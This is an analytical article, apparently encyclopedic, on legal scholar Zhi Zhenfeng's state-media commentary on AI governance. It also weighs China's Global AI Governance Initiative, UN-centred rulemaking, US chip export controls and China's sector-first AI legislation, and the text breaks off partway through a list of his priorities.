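# Zhi Zhenfeng's state-media commentary on global AI governance and US technology policy

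## Who Zhi Zhenfeng is and where his commentary appears

Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on internet law and AI regulation. He is a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and he comments on AI law in state media, meaning outlets that the Chinese state or the Communist Party owns or runs. Chinese scholars use these outlets to discuss who should make the international rules for AI. China's government set out its position on that question in October 2023 in a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"). Scholars also discuss US technology policy, especially the export controls that ban the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a license for it. They also discuss how China should legislate for AI at home, where it has no comprehensive AI law and has so far relied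 on sector-specific legislation, meaning separate rules for particular uses. Nearly everything that can be traced to Zhi himself concerns this domestic question.

### His post and the academy

The fullest description of Zhi's position comes from the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), whose reporter Chen Lei interviewed him in the summer of 2026. The resulting article, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026, roughly "Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development"), describes him as a research fellow at the Institute of Law and chief editor of the *Blue Book of Internet Rule of Law* (网络法治蓝皮书). Blue books are serial reports in which Chinese research institutes survey a field. The article also says that he receives the State Council's special allowance, a stipend that China's cabinet grants to experts for outstanding work. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026)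 gives the same post, but it is an English abridgement of the same interview and so does not independently confirm it.

The Chinese title translated as "research fellow", 研究员, is the highest research grade in the academy and corresponds to a full professorship at a university, so the English slightly understates the rank.

CASS is the Chinese state's main research institution for the humanities and social sciences. It dates from 1977 and sits directly under the State Council. Its institutes publish academic work and advise the Party and the government, and its researchers are public employees. The academy also takes part in the Party's ideological work by housing a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought. Chen Ying, a special research fellow at that centre, co-wrote *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), which People's Daily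 printed on its theory page on 20 August 2026.

Zhi works inside the system whose laws he assesses, and his employer, CASS, has an interest in being useful to the people who write them. He is not a government spokesman, however. A research post at CASS carries no power to make policy, and what a fellow tells a newspaper does not commit any ministry.

### The outlets

People's Daily is the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Officials and Party members read it to learn the current line, and scholars set out that line at length on its theory page. The same organisation publishes Global Times, a more combative tabloid on international affairs. Its Chinese edition has a mass readership at home, while its English edition addresses foreigners. Global Times also pays to reach readers abroad. In August 2026 it distributed its piece *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*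 (2026) through PR Newswire, a commercial press-release service, and the website of the Australian news agency AAP carried it.

China Daily, founded in 1981, is an English-language newspaper under the Party's propaganda department. Its readers are foreign diplomats, business people, journalists and academics, along with Chinese readers of English. Legal Daily belongs to the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the courts and the police. It has a narrower readership of judges, prosecutors, police, lawyers and justice officials, so an interview there about draft legislation reaches many of the people who will have to apply the final law.

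Guangming Daily (光明日报), like People's Daily, is a Central Committee newspaper, but it has a different audience. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, describes it as the Party's main intellectual and cultural paper, addressed more to academics, educators, writers and scientists than to the general political reader. The article Cowhig translates, a professor's essay on AI and cybersecurity law, later appeared in the Party's ideological journal Qiushi. Such reprinting is routine in Chinese state media, so a count of anyone's publications can include the same article more than once.

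### The pieces that can be traced to him

Two pieces on AI governance carry Zhi's views under his name:

- 3 July 2026, Legal Daily: interview in Chinese with Zhi and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, on how China should legislate for AI.
- 5 July 2026, China Daily: English excerpts from that interview, on the same subject.

The list may well be missing older articles or quotations, because name searches work poorly in Chinese newspaper archives. It contains nothing from People's Daily or Global Times and nothing on US technology policy.

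The two entries are in substance one conversation. On the day Legal Daily published the interview, Guangming Daily's website, the state portal China.com.cn and the provincial broadcaster in Guizhou all reposted it under a longer headline about experts' advice on AI legislation. Counting each web address in the search results as a separate piece would give Zhi five pieces in three days. The reposts show that editors elsewhere thought the interview was worth carrying, or at least safe to carry.

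### Signed articles, quoted remarks and interviews

Signed articles reveal the most about a scholar's own view, because the author chooses the order of the argument and what to concede, and has to answer for the whole. *TikTok ban* (Zhao, 2025), published in January 2025 by the state broadcaster's international channel CGTN, is a good example by one of Zhi's colleagues at the academy. Zhao Kang, an assistant researcher at the CASS institute for journalism, attacks the American ban on the video app as regulatory overreach. An editor's note attributes the opinions to Zhao and "not necessarily" to CGTN, but gives no information about what the editors asked for or cut. Zhao's views should not be attributed to Zhi just because the two men share an employer.

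A quoted remark is much weaker evidence. A reporter interviews an expert, perhaps for half an hour, and picks a sentence or two that suits a story whose direction is already fixed. Any reservations the expert had are the most likely part to be cut. Some reports omit even the expert's name. In the Global Times news report *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, Zhang and Chen (2025) credit unnamed "analysts" with the judgement that the plan shows China acting as a responsible major country. Readers cannot tell who said this, how many people did, or in what words.

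The interview falls between these. The scholar speaks at length, but the newspaper sets the questions and edits the answers. In the Chinese text, each answer appears under the speaker's name, so readers can tell Zhi's answers from Dai's. China Daily removed the questions and names and ran the excerpts together as continuous prose, which misleads anyone who reads only the English version.

The version that the Guizhou broadcaster reposted makes it possible to tell who said most of the merged material. China Daily's opening paragraph, on the regulatory toolkit that China built up from social media, gaming and e-commerce, condenses an answer by Dai. The later passages on an "agenda framework" and on balancing stability with flexibility are also Dai's. In the middle, Zhi argues for sector-specific rules first and a comprehensive law later, and lists priorities for the next three to five years.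 The closing sentence, on deeper global cooperation, has no clear counterpart in Zhi's answers and is best left uncredited.

The abridgement also changed some of what Zhi did say. In Chinese he introduces his list of priorities with "personally, I think" (个人认为), but the English drops the phrase, so one scholar's opinion reads like a programme. The English also omits his statement crediting China's record in AI legislation to work under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. China Daily replaces his call to turn the Initiative into practical measures with a reference to the "evolving global AI governance architecture", and reduces his answer on when a comprehensive law would be appropriate to a clause about necessary conditions.

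These look like ordinary cuts for foreign readers, and the newspaper labels the text as excerpts. But anyone who reads only the English would conclude that Zhi never mentioned the Initiative, and would attribute several of Dai's ideas to him. The Chinese text is more reliable where the two differ.

### What editorial control does to the evidence

Editors at all these newspapers work under Party supervision and decide which scholars to approach, what to ask and what to print. Scholars know this before they are interviewed. A scholar who thought a major policy was mistaken would probably not be asked about it, or would discuss only the parts he could support.

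Zhi's agreement with official policy is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the views are his own. The published interview could read the same whether he reached his views through years of work on internet law and the government happens to share them, had private doubts and left them out, or was told by an editor what was wanted. CASS also advises the government, so a scholar there may agree with a policy because he or his colleagues helped to shape it, a possibility that critics of state media tend to overlook.

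Such control still leaves scholars some room to express doubts. The newsletter article *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* translates and annotates a conversation on the theory page of People's Daily between Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University. All three support the official position that international AI rules should come mainly from the United Nations, but they are not optimistic about its prospects. Song remarks that some countries with less developed AI are not very keen to help build a global system, an awkward point because China presents itself as the champion of those countries. Xue complains that overlapping international mechanisms leave governments in a "maze of rules". According to the newsletter's commentary, the conversation shows deep scepticism throughout about whether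 the principles can produce results.

So a Party newspaper will print doubts about whether a policy can work, at least from senior people who endorse its aim. An absence of doubt is therefore slightly more informative than it would be under tighter control. In Zhi's case it is still weak evidence, because Legal Daily asked him about domestic legislation and he had little occasion to assess the UN.

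Some parts of the interview are more informative than others. Zhi's first answer mostly recites the legislative plans that the State Council and the national legislature's standing committee published in May 2026, and any well-informed Chinese lawyer could have given it. The State Council's plan, as he quotes it, lists data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security without ranking them, but Zhi picks out the circulation of data, algorithms and computing power as the area where legal rules are scarcest and where the lack of them holds industry back the most. He may have taken that ranking from colleagues or companies, and an editor would have no reason to object to it. Still, it goes beyond the plan, and he presents it as his personal opinion.

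## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the case for UN-led rules

Zhi's only known recommendation on the Initiative, made in the July 2026 Legal Daily interview, is to turn it into practical measures. In his known remarks, he does not discuss its individual provisions, specify which measures he wants, or say whether governments should agree on them at the UN.

Zhi supports the Initiative, but his wording still carries a mild judgement that its practical side was unfinished nearly three years after the launch. Others in Beijing used much the same formula that month. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is subtitled "From principles to practice" and treats the Initiative as the normative foundation for later Chinese proposals. Zhi may have had those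 proposals in mind, or he could equally have meant domestic legislation, the subject of his interview.

### The launch and the first commentaries

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang points out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the UK's AI Safety Summit was only two weeks away and that the timing helped China set the tone. Britain had invited about thirty countries, including China, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. Xi spoke mostly to developing countries, many of which had little AI industry and had not been invited to Britain.

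The People's Daily commentary *China voices to lead global AI governance* (2023) praises the Initiative as a strong voice for developing countries and as proof of China's leading role. Its byline, He Yin, is a pen name the newspaper uses for articles on international affairs, so the piece represents the paper's line rather than one scholar's opinion. It quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres on the need for urgency but omits the Initiative's provisions on a UN institution and on obeying other countries' laws. In November 2023, the Party's main newspaper was presenting the Initiative chiefly as a claim to equal opportunity, with less emphasis on the UN.

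Eight days after Xi's speech, the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily published an interview about AI and the rule of law with Gao Shaolin, a consultant to the China Law Society's legislation association, written up by Gong (2023) in *Progress in AI Legislation*. In November, an expert named Zhang told Global Times that China was still a follower in the AI industry. This is in tension with the People's Daily commentary, though a country can lead in diplomacy while trailing in technology. A follower also has a clear interest in forums where votes do not depend on technical strength.

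### What the text commits governments to

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* has a short preamble and eleven provisions. The provisions are non-binding proposals, nearly all phrased with "should".

The opening provision makes human wellbeing the goal of AI development, provided that developers ensure "social security" and respect the "rights and interests of humanity". The Chinese term translated as "social security", 社会安全, means public safety, not welfare payments. The rights belong to humanity as a whole. Later provisions protect personal privacy and forbid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, but the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the document.

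The sovereignty provision requires anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad to respect the other country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The ministry's Chinese text adds that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), a duty missing from the official English version. Both versions oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. But the Chinese text specifically opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) to do so, which points at the countries with the strongest AI industries, whereas the English reads as a rule for everyone. Chinese companies that sell AI abroad would also have to obey local law, and the Chinese wording would put them under foreign courts more explicitly than the English does.

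Under the provision on equality, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The ministry calls for sharing knowledge and releasing AI technologies as open source. In the same provision, it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, its usual language for US restrictions. An equal right to develop AI is of little use to a country without chips, electricity or engineers. In a later provision, the ministry promises such countries cooperation and assistance but gives no funding amounts or deadlines.

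The provision on testing comes closest to ordinary regulation. It proposes a system for assessing AI by level of risk, with stricter management for riskier uses. It also calls for developers to keep AI under human control and make it traceable. It does not define the risk levels, specify who would do the testing or identify any capability that should halt development. The ministry asks only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" on military AI, especially from major countries.

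Another provision, the closest to Zhi's field, recommends establishing AI laws gradually. This fits well with his preference for sector-specific rules now and a comprehensive law later. But he was advising China's own legislature, so the similarity does not show that he was commenting on the provision.

The UN appears at the very end of the Initiative, in the provision on giving developing countries a larger voice. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits China only to discussions and gives the future institution no powers. A separate provision calls for consensus-based decisions, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between national policies. If consensus means that no state objects, any government, including China's, could block a rule it disliked. The 2023 text therefore falls short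 of endorsing UN-centred governance, the position that governments should make international AI rules mainly through the UN. Chinese writers have since moved closer to that position, describing the UN as the "main channel". The Initiative nevertheless remains the reference text, and China's written contribution of November 2025 to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development begins with it.

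### The argument for UN-centred governance

Since Zhi's remarks concern domestic law, the argument has to come from other Chinese scholars and officials. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Serious AI risks cross borders, so no country can control them with its own laws alone.
2. International rules are therefore necessary, and they are legitimate only if the countries they affect can take part in making them on equal terms.
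3. The UN is the only general political forum in which practically every country has a seat.
4. Governments should therefore make the main international rules on AI through the UN.

Some AI risks do cross borders, including the propaganda campaigns and new biochemical agents designed with the help of AI that Huang mentions. But national regulators can deal with most of the harm from biased hiring software or careless handling of medical records, and much of the Initiative concerns problems of this kind, including privacy and discrimination. Xiao also argues that global governance cannot succeed if every country writes entirely separate rules. That is a good argument for compatible standards, but regulators can also negotiate those in groups smaller than the UN.

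A cross-border risk also doesn't always need a worldwide agreement. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so an agreement between those two governments might reduce the gravest dangers faster than a text that 193 countries have to negotiate. The two governments seem to see some merit in this, since according to CISS they agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI outside the UN. CISS has also held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

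The premise about legitimacy has the best evidence behind it. An article from Fudan University treats equal participation, both in setting the agenda and in voting on the result, as an important source of legitimacy. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, while seven countries took part in all of them. Most of the excluded countries were in the developing world, and they will still use products that companies designed around rules made by others.

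Equal participation by governments is only one kind of legitimacy. A government may represent its citizens badly, and rules that fail to prevent harm lose authority even if many countries voted for them. A small group of countries can also set rules for its own members without wronging anyone else. The complaint about exclusion has force when outsiders must meet the group's standards to trade but had no part in writing them. However, Song Guoyou questioned in People's Daily how keen less advanced countries are to take part, which weakens the assumption that exclusion is the main obstacle.

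Nearly every country has a seat at the UN, but the companies that control the leading models do not. Countries with seats also don't have equal influence. Jiang Tianjiao, writing for Fudan University in September 2025, says developing countries depend on foreign technology and are short of technical capacity, which weakens their voice on standards. A diplomat with no specialists to consult can vote on a testing standard but will struggle to improve it.

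The argument also assumes that the UN can make rules that work, a premise its supporters tend to leave unstated. In *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) write that the UN has the greatest potential to become the central platform but is still working towards that role in an increasingly fragmented field. On that reading, the argument strongly supports using the UN to agree on general principles, pool scientific knowledge and help poorer countries, but gives much weaker support for having it set technical limits for the most powerful models.

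### What the UN has built so far

The General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States drafted the first, adopted on 21 March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it. China drafted the second, adopted on 1 July, on helping countries build AI capacity, and the United States supported it. The second passed by consensus, as the Chinese-language website of Global Times reported. At that point the two rivals could agree on general aims, though the American text stresses human rights throughout an AI system's life and the Chinese text stresses access.

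The advisory body's report, published that September, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not propose an international AI agency, the kind of institution that the Initiative had suggested discussing. Governments accepted both recommendations in the Global Digital Compact the same month, and the Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess research on the technology's risks and opportunities but cannot issue orders. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other participants that produces no binding rules.

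The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The margin shows how widely other governments support a UN role, but the US vote shows the limits of the argument that the UN includes everyone, since the country with the most advanced AI companies rejected even an advisory panel.

### Objections and replies

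Critics call the UN too slow for AI, and the dates support them. The Secretary-General set up the advisory body in October 2023, the month of the Initiative, and the Assembly scheduled the first global dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. Developers released several generations of AI models in between. Zhang Guihong of Fudan University thinks the UN's work is speeding up. *Proactive smart watch* (2025), Zhang's article for China Daily, cites a UN count of 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies, with the number of projects up 79 percent. But the figure measures activity, and it includes agencies' own uses of AI as well as their work on rules. A better reply to the critics is that smaller groups have often produced voluntary principles too, such as the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. Yet the European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024, so a smaller group can move faster when its members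 have already agreed to make law together.

China's call for speed is in tension with the process it prescribes. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that countries should form a broadly agreed framework "as soon as possible". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, includes the remark as an encouraging sign. But the Initiative prescribes a gradual approach and consensus, which are among the reasons UN negotiations take so long.

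A more serious worry is that the sovereignty provision protects censorship. A foreign chatbot that accurately answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings would break Chinese law, which requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Initiative would require its supplier to comply, and the Chinese government could describe the accurate answer as interference in China's social order. Defenders can reply that every country expects foreign companies to obey local law, as does the European Union, and that a small country has good reason to fear a foreign platform it cannot regulate. This reply works for consumer protection or data security but not for political speech, because the Initiative does not oblige governments to keep their own laws within human rights standards. The American-drafted resolution, which China co-sponsored, partly supplies that limit, so Chinese diplomats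 can hardly object in principle to adding it.

The last objection is that China recommends the UN while building its own organisation. *Nation boosts global AI governance* (2025), a page from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, reports that Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same 2025 conference, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. This became the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement, and Barbara Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, dates its official launch to 17 July 2026, at that year's conference in Shanghai. The UN had scheduled its own first dialogue for the same month.

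The new organisation has 29 members, fewer than the 38 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments follow. If a narrow membership undermines the legitimacy of the OECD's rules, it also undermines the legitimacy of the new organisation's rules. China also stands to gain from hosting the organisation. SESEC, a project that reports on Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, observed in 2023 that support for developing countries could bring China economic benefits and strengthen its leadership among them.

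China's supporters can answer that founding members are always few, and that an organisation providing training and computing power does not compete with the UN, which has little money for either. This is fair as long as the organisation only provides assistance. If it begins to write technical standards that members adopt along with Chinese equipment, it will compete with the UN, as Chinese scholars accuse Western-led groups of doing. The UN's advisory panel and yearly dialogue could not prevent that. Governments are due to meet for the second dialogue in New York in 2027.

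## Criticism of US export controls and technology restrictions

Zhi has no known published remarks on US chip controls, the TikTok law or any other American technology measure. He comes closest in his July 2026 interview, where he discusses computing power, which the chip controls restrict. But the obstacle he identifies is a lack of domestic law, and he does not discuss the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy. Chinese ministries, newspapers and other scholars have criticized the US measures, but their criticism is not evidence of his view.

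### The measures

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them. According to *当交易遇见管制（3）* (Li, Zi and Gao, 2024), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rules, the bureau added these goods to its control list, restricted other goods if the buyer would use them in a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory, and limited the help that Americans could give to Chinese chipmaking. It also used the "foreign direct product rule", under which a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need an American license.

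The American chip designer Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that fell just below the limits. On 17 October 2023 the bureau changed the thresholds to cover them. Xi announced the Initiative the next day. It opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, and it also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials had presumably finished the text before they saw the new rule, so the 2022 controls are more likely to be its target.

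A third round followed on 2 December 2024. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes it as focused on Huawei and SMIC, the designer and the manufacturer central to China's effort to make its own advanced chips.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred, and all other countries faced limits on quantity. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

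The United States has since loosened some restrictions and tightened others. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case. In March, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department was inviting companies to export complete packages of American AI technology, after press reports that the bureau was drafting a new tiered review for chip exports. In June the department moved to close what it called loopholes. A Global Times report republished by CCPIT seems to discuss the same measure, which applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. In mid-2026 the controls of 2022 to 2024 were still the basis of US policy, but there was a licensing route for some older chips, and Chinese companies had less room to buy through foreign subsidiaries.

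Separately, Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Wang and Lee (2026) recount in *The Exception That Persists* that the dispute ended with a majority-American joint venture.

### Washington's reasons

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies such as AI. Harithas and Schumacher treat this speech as the start of the chip export control policy in *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, a Chinese translation of their study for the Washington think tank CSIS. They interpret the controls as meant to weaken China's AI capability over the long run, with little concern for its technology at the time.

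The security argument for the controls is that advanced AI will strengthen armies and intelligence services, and that it needs large numbers of advanced chips. Only the United States and a few allies can supply the best ones, so withholding them should slow a military rival. The difficulty is that the same chips also serve hospitals and online shops. American officials reply that they cannot inspect Chinese data centres, and that Chinese policy encourages the army to draw on civilian technology. These are reasonable grounds for broad controls. But Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead goes well beyond keeping chips out of weapons programmes, and it gives Chinese critics their best evidence that the policy is also about economic rivalry.

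### Whether the controls are unlawful or unfair

In May 2025, Global Times quoted Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calling American guidance on Chinese chips "long-arm jurisdiction", a phrase Chinese officials use for any attempt by Washington to apply its laws abroad. In a report that CCPIT republished, Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy under China's Commerce Ministry, argued that singling out companies by where they are headquartered goes against the principles of the multilateral trading system.

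China challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December, but no tribunal has ruled on the claim that they are unlawful. Under WTO law, members may restrict trade to protect essential security interests. The US government maintains that each country decides for itself when this exception applies, while WTO panels have held that they can review such claims. The WTO's appeal body has not functioned since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

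Chinese legal scholarship is more cautious than the newspapers. Ma Mingjun (2024), writing in the *Chinese Review of International Law*, argues that states need to apply export controls abroad because the controls would otherwise be easy to evade. He traces the dispute to particular practices, such as claiming authority over goods because of where they originated, and concedes that some of the international rules are vague. He also rejects the idea that a state may do whatever international law does not expressly forbid. On this view, each American rule needs to be examined separately. The American law professor Bill Dodge notes in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* that China applies its own laws abroad on the same bases that it criticises the United States for using.

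The complaint is most persuasive about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. On 12 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, reasoning that Huawei had probably relied on American technology without a license. A Malaysian company using one in Malaysia would have been breaking US law. The department softened this to a warning about risks within days, as China Daily's *Latest achievements of Chinese companies show US' tech curbs a futile proposition* (2025) points out.

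China told the WTO in 2020 that US restrictions on TikTok and WeChat were "clearly inconsistent" with WTO rules, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *China accuses U.S. of violating WTO rules in TikTok, WeChat moves*. In an interview for GZERO Media's *US TikTok ban*, Nick Burns, then US ambassador in Beijing, called China's later complaints about TikTok a double standard because China blocks Facebook, Google and X. Beijing usually answers that those companies may operate in China if they obey Chinese law. The cases do differ, because the 2024 US law targeted TikTok's ownership, which the company could not fix by changing its conduct. But the Initiative calls on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where they sell, with no exception for laws about ownership.

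### The supply chain and the developing countries

China's Commerce Ministry complained on 4 June 2026 that American controls had seriously undermined the stability of chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls...* (2026). Some American companies share the worry. Li Li's *Chinese Chip Industry Association Cautions Against U.S. Export Controls* reports that the chip industry associations of both countries, which represent companies that lose sales, warned against broad controls within two days of each other in July 2023. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after Washington restricted the H20, a chip the company had designed for China.

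So far the split is mostly confined to the most advanced products. Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours tighter controls, told a congressional committee in November 2025 that China had imported $385 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil (McGuire, 2025). He cited the figure to show China's dependence, but it also shows how much of the trade survived. China's drive for separate supply predates the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces a national semiconductor policy back to 2014. The controls made that policy more urgent, and China has discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

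The best evidence for the claim about developing countries was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of them. Washington withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, so most of that harm never happened. Some remains, because the October 2023 controls also required licenses for sales to several dozen other countries, including Vietnam and the Gulf states. Many poorer countries, though, lack the money and electricity to buy and run enough chips to reach an American quota.

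CGTN (2025) argues that pressure on other countries to avoid Huawei's chips violates their right to choose their own path in AI. This is a better argument than the one about quotas, since a cheaper Chinese chip may be the only one a government can afford. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University goes further in the Party journal Qiushi, arguing that American companies' dominance at every level of technology is itself bad for other countries (the article is summarised in Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*). The complaints that America sells too much technology and that it withholds it are compatible, because a country that depends on one supplier, whether American or Huawei, suffers most when that supplier stops selling.

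### Whether the controls fail

CGTN also argues that the controls have failed to achieve their goal and have spurred rapid progress at Huawei and other Chinese chip companies. The Commerce Ministry, however, said the controls had severely harmed Chinese companies. These claims could both be true if the companies' current losses eventually lead to a stronger industry, but that would mean the controls are working for now.

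Figures from 2025 show a large gap in hardware. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips had five times the performance of China's best and that American production was far greater. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas analysts had expected Nvidia to ship about a million H20s to China in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. McGuire and Kessler both had a policy to defend, and Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, though this uses more electricity. Still, nothing from the Chinese side suggests that the gap was small. Steinfeld (2025), in an American law journal, also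 judges that the controls appear to have significantly affected China's chip industry.

Chinese developers have done better with models than with chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that was close to the best American ones. It had trained the model on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the October 2023 rule. The model's success is evidence against the expectation that the controls would stop Chinese AI, but it is little evidence of how Chinese companies would fare without American hardware.

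Evidence of smuggling is similarly ambiguous, because it shows that buyers can evade the controls but also suggests that Chinese chips are worse or scarcer than the restricted ones. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a Singapore prosecution over servers smuggled into Malaysia, and a market in Shenzhen where vendors reported selling hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. More chips may have got through legally. A single unnamed industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands through the route that Washington later closed.

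When Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, CSIS called it a legitimate breakthrough but warned against treating controls that miss some of their aims as strategically useless. Commentators in state media regularly do this. There is good evidence that the controls slowed China's access to computing power but did not stop its AI companies. Whether they will have helped the United States in ten years depends largely on how soon China can make advanced chips in quantity, which CSIS considers a greater threat to the policy than smuggling.

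### China's own export controls

China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in July 2023. Global Times called this a "warning" that China would not passively let others squeeze it out of the chip supply chain, according to Al Jazeera's *China's export curbs a 'warning' to US, state media says*. In December 2024, a day after the third round of American chip rules, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a close copy of the American foreign direct product rule. It then suspended the controls for a year after talks with Washington.

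The Chinese government has also expanded its legal means of retaliation. Hiroshige Nakagawa, a lawyer writing in Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly* (2026), counts 119 organisations that China placed on its export control list between January 2025 and 22 June 2026, though it has since suspended or removed some. Two State Council regulations of April 2026 add to these powers. One supplements China's authority to retaliate against foreign companies that carry out another country's sanctions, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). A company with business in both countries may therefore face penalties in China for obeying American law.

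Beijing responds that its controls are defensive and lawful. The Commerce Ministry said in October 2025 that they were not export bans and that it would license eligible civilian sales. China did start later than the United States, and much of what it has done was in response to American measures. But the 2024 measure was a ban that named the United States. "Warning" is also an odd description of a rule that exists only to keep sensitive metals out of weapons. If the Initiative's phrase "unilateral coercive measures" covers the American chip rules, it seems to cover the Chinese controls too.

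### After the May 2026 agreement on a dialogue

Both of Zhi's known pieces came after the American and Chinese governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, so there is no way to tell whether the dialogue softened his tone.

Official criticism continued after the agreement, and within weeks the Commerce Ministry attacked the closing of chip loopholes. On 14 July People's Daily ran a commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026) urging countries to discard the "narrow thinking of zero-sum games", a milder form of the same complaint. The Foreign Ministry sounded more cooperative on 15 September, when a reporter asked about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and did not mention chips. The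 difference may have little to do with the dialogue, because Guo was asked about risk and the Commerce Ministry about a new trade restriction.

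## China's way of making AI law as a model

In the July 2026 Legal Daily interview, Zhi recommends making rules for particular uses of AI first and a comprehensive law later. He also hopes that Chinese practice will contribute to global governance, but mentions this only briefly.

### Sector rules first

Zhi starts from existing law. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law apply to AI as they do to anything else. Statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information add more specific duties, and the legislature has written AI provisions into the revised Cybersecurity Law. Below these statutes, ministries have issued rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) and generative AI. Zhi calls this kind of lawmaking "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵). The phrase is an official one. Global Times' Chinese website reports that Wu Zeng, a vice-minister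 of justice, used it in 2026 about government legislation in general.

Zhi argues that regulators have practice in this method and have used it to deal with problems such as the abuse of facial recognition. He also argues that AI works so differently across industries that separate rules can be more precise, whereas a law covering everything might end up with vague principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and experimental legislation would provide experience for a national law. His point about precision is the strongest. His claim that existing rules have worked is mostly assertion, since he gives no figures on complaints, accidents or enforcement.

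Zhi thinks the timing of a comprehensive AI law depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing rules are working. These are sensible things to know before legislating, but he doesn't say how much legislators need to know. AI changes so quickly that an opponent of legislation could argue in any year that they don't yet know enough.

### Four priorities

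For the next three to five years, Zhi recommends work in four areas:

1. **Data, algorithms and computing power.** The law should help these circulate, and settle which training data developers may use, who owns data and who shares the income from it.
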